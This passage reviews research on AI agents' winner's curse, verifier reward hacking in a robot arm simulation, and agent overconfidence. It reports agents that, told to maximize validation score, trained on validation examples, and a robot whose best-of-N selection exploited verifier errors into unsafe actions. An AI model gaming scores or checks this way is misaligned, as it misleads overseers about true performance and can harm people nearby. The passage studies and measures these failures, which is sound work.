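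The main evidence against a large winner's curse in automated research comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026). They ran Claude-based agents on eight tasks, from classifying images to training a small language model. An agent could try up to several hundred changes and see a validation score after each one. Validation results stayed close to hidden test results throughout the runs.

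They argue that successful research strategies are short. After each improvement, another model summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the original code. It matched the original performance to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that fits into a few words, such as a choice of architecture and batch size, can't contain much information about particular validation examples.

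In a second test, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. They did as well as agents that saw the full scores, and this restriction allows a mathematical guarantee. If the feedback can lead to at most M different final models, and the validation set has n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the chosen model's measured accuracy is at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

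With 50 submissions and seven improvements, M is about 14 million. The formula gives 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples, with a 5% error allowance divided among the seven improvements. The differences on the classification tasks were smaller, at 0.0 to 1.9 points. With only 16 examples, the formula would give 83 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

The size of the validation sets explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang's loops. For a model with 90% accuracy, a score on 5,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The best of 100 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 1 point too high. With 16 examples, the standard error is 7.5 points. Seven of Bertran and colleagues' tasks used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, and the language-modelling task used 5 million tokens, so simply picking the highest score would inflate it little.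 Short strategies may matter more for ruling out a different failure, in which an agent gradually fits its program to the validation data.

The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden test result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. A fresh agent with a 128-token summary reproduced none of these 38 results and all but 6 of the other 64, so the method detects this kind of overfitting fairly accurately.

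### Robots that simulate several actions

When a robot acts on its highest-scoring plan, an error in the score can have physical consequences. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence in a physics simulator and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the start of the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again.

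The researchers put three kinds of error into the verifier's simulator. One added noise to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. The robot itself moved in an accurate simulation, so they could compare the predicted result of each action with its actual result.

When the simulated arm was over-responsive, using more candidates eventually made the robot less safe in one group of difficult tasks near human hands. As the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, the share of episodes it completed without breaking a safety rule fell from 82% to 70%, and the share with a violation rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the change could partly be chance, and the researchers chose this group because it showed the effect strongly.

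The overall result was milder. Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier, the same increase raised safe completion to 49.8% and lowered violations to 4.5%. The errors therefore eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

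A safety filter based on the same verifier can't catch the unsafe actions that the verifier predicts to be safe. For the test with noisy object positions, the researchers reanalyzed decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates, using a rule that rejected every action with a predicted violation and picked the remaining action with the most predicted progress. The rule selected an unsafe action 95 times when choosing from the first five candidates and 161 times when choosing from all 75.

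Part of this rise may have the same cause as the errors from retried tests. The rule picks nothing if every candidate looks unsafe, and the count excludes those decisions. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to look safe, so the robot acts in more situations, including some where every candidate is dangerous.

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. The first picked a candidate at random, giving much higher probability to those with high scores. At the best settings, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. It helped only slightly when object positions were noisy. The best amount of randomness depended on the type of error, so an operator would need to know how the verifier tends to fail.

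The second remedy changed how much weight the score gave to safety and to progress. With the new weights, safe completion on the tasks near human hands rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, instead of falling. But on a wider set of tasks, the new weights made little difference for the over-responsive arm and made results worse for the under-responsive one.

### Overconfident forecasts without any selection

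Agents often overestimate their chances even when they have only one plan. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models each attempt 100 difficult software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 77%. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% and estimated 73%, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and estimated 61%. No solution was chosen for its estimate, so none of these gaps comes from a winner's curse.

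Asking the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. For GPT, this prompt lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. Fitting a simple map from GPT's original estimates to the observed results reduced the error to 1 point, although 100 tasks are few for such a fit.

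The estimates also barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. A correct solution got a higher estimate than an incorrect one 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. If an agent used estimates this weak to choose among several solutions to one task, the highest estimate would probably rise with the number of solutions while the success rate hardly changed.

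High estimates lead agents to accept work that they should decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model gained $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline at no cost. They chose the contracts so that each model could fulfil about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could fulfil would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

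The models chose sensibly given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so they earned less than they could have. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts after seeing its own failures, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it improved mainly by requiring a higher probability before accepting.

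Agents are also too optimistic about how much work remains. *BAGEN* (2026) reports tests in which agents repeatedly predicted how much more of their budget they would need to finish a task. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, they underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones.

None of these three studies had agents choose among several plans by their forecasts, so they don't show how much selection would add to overconfidence. It may add little for some models because their forecasts are already close to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99% when it estimated its chances before starting the software tasks.
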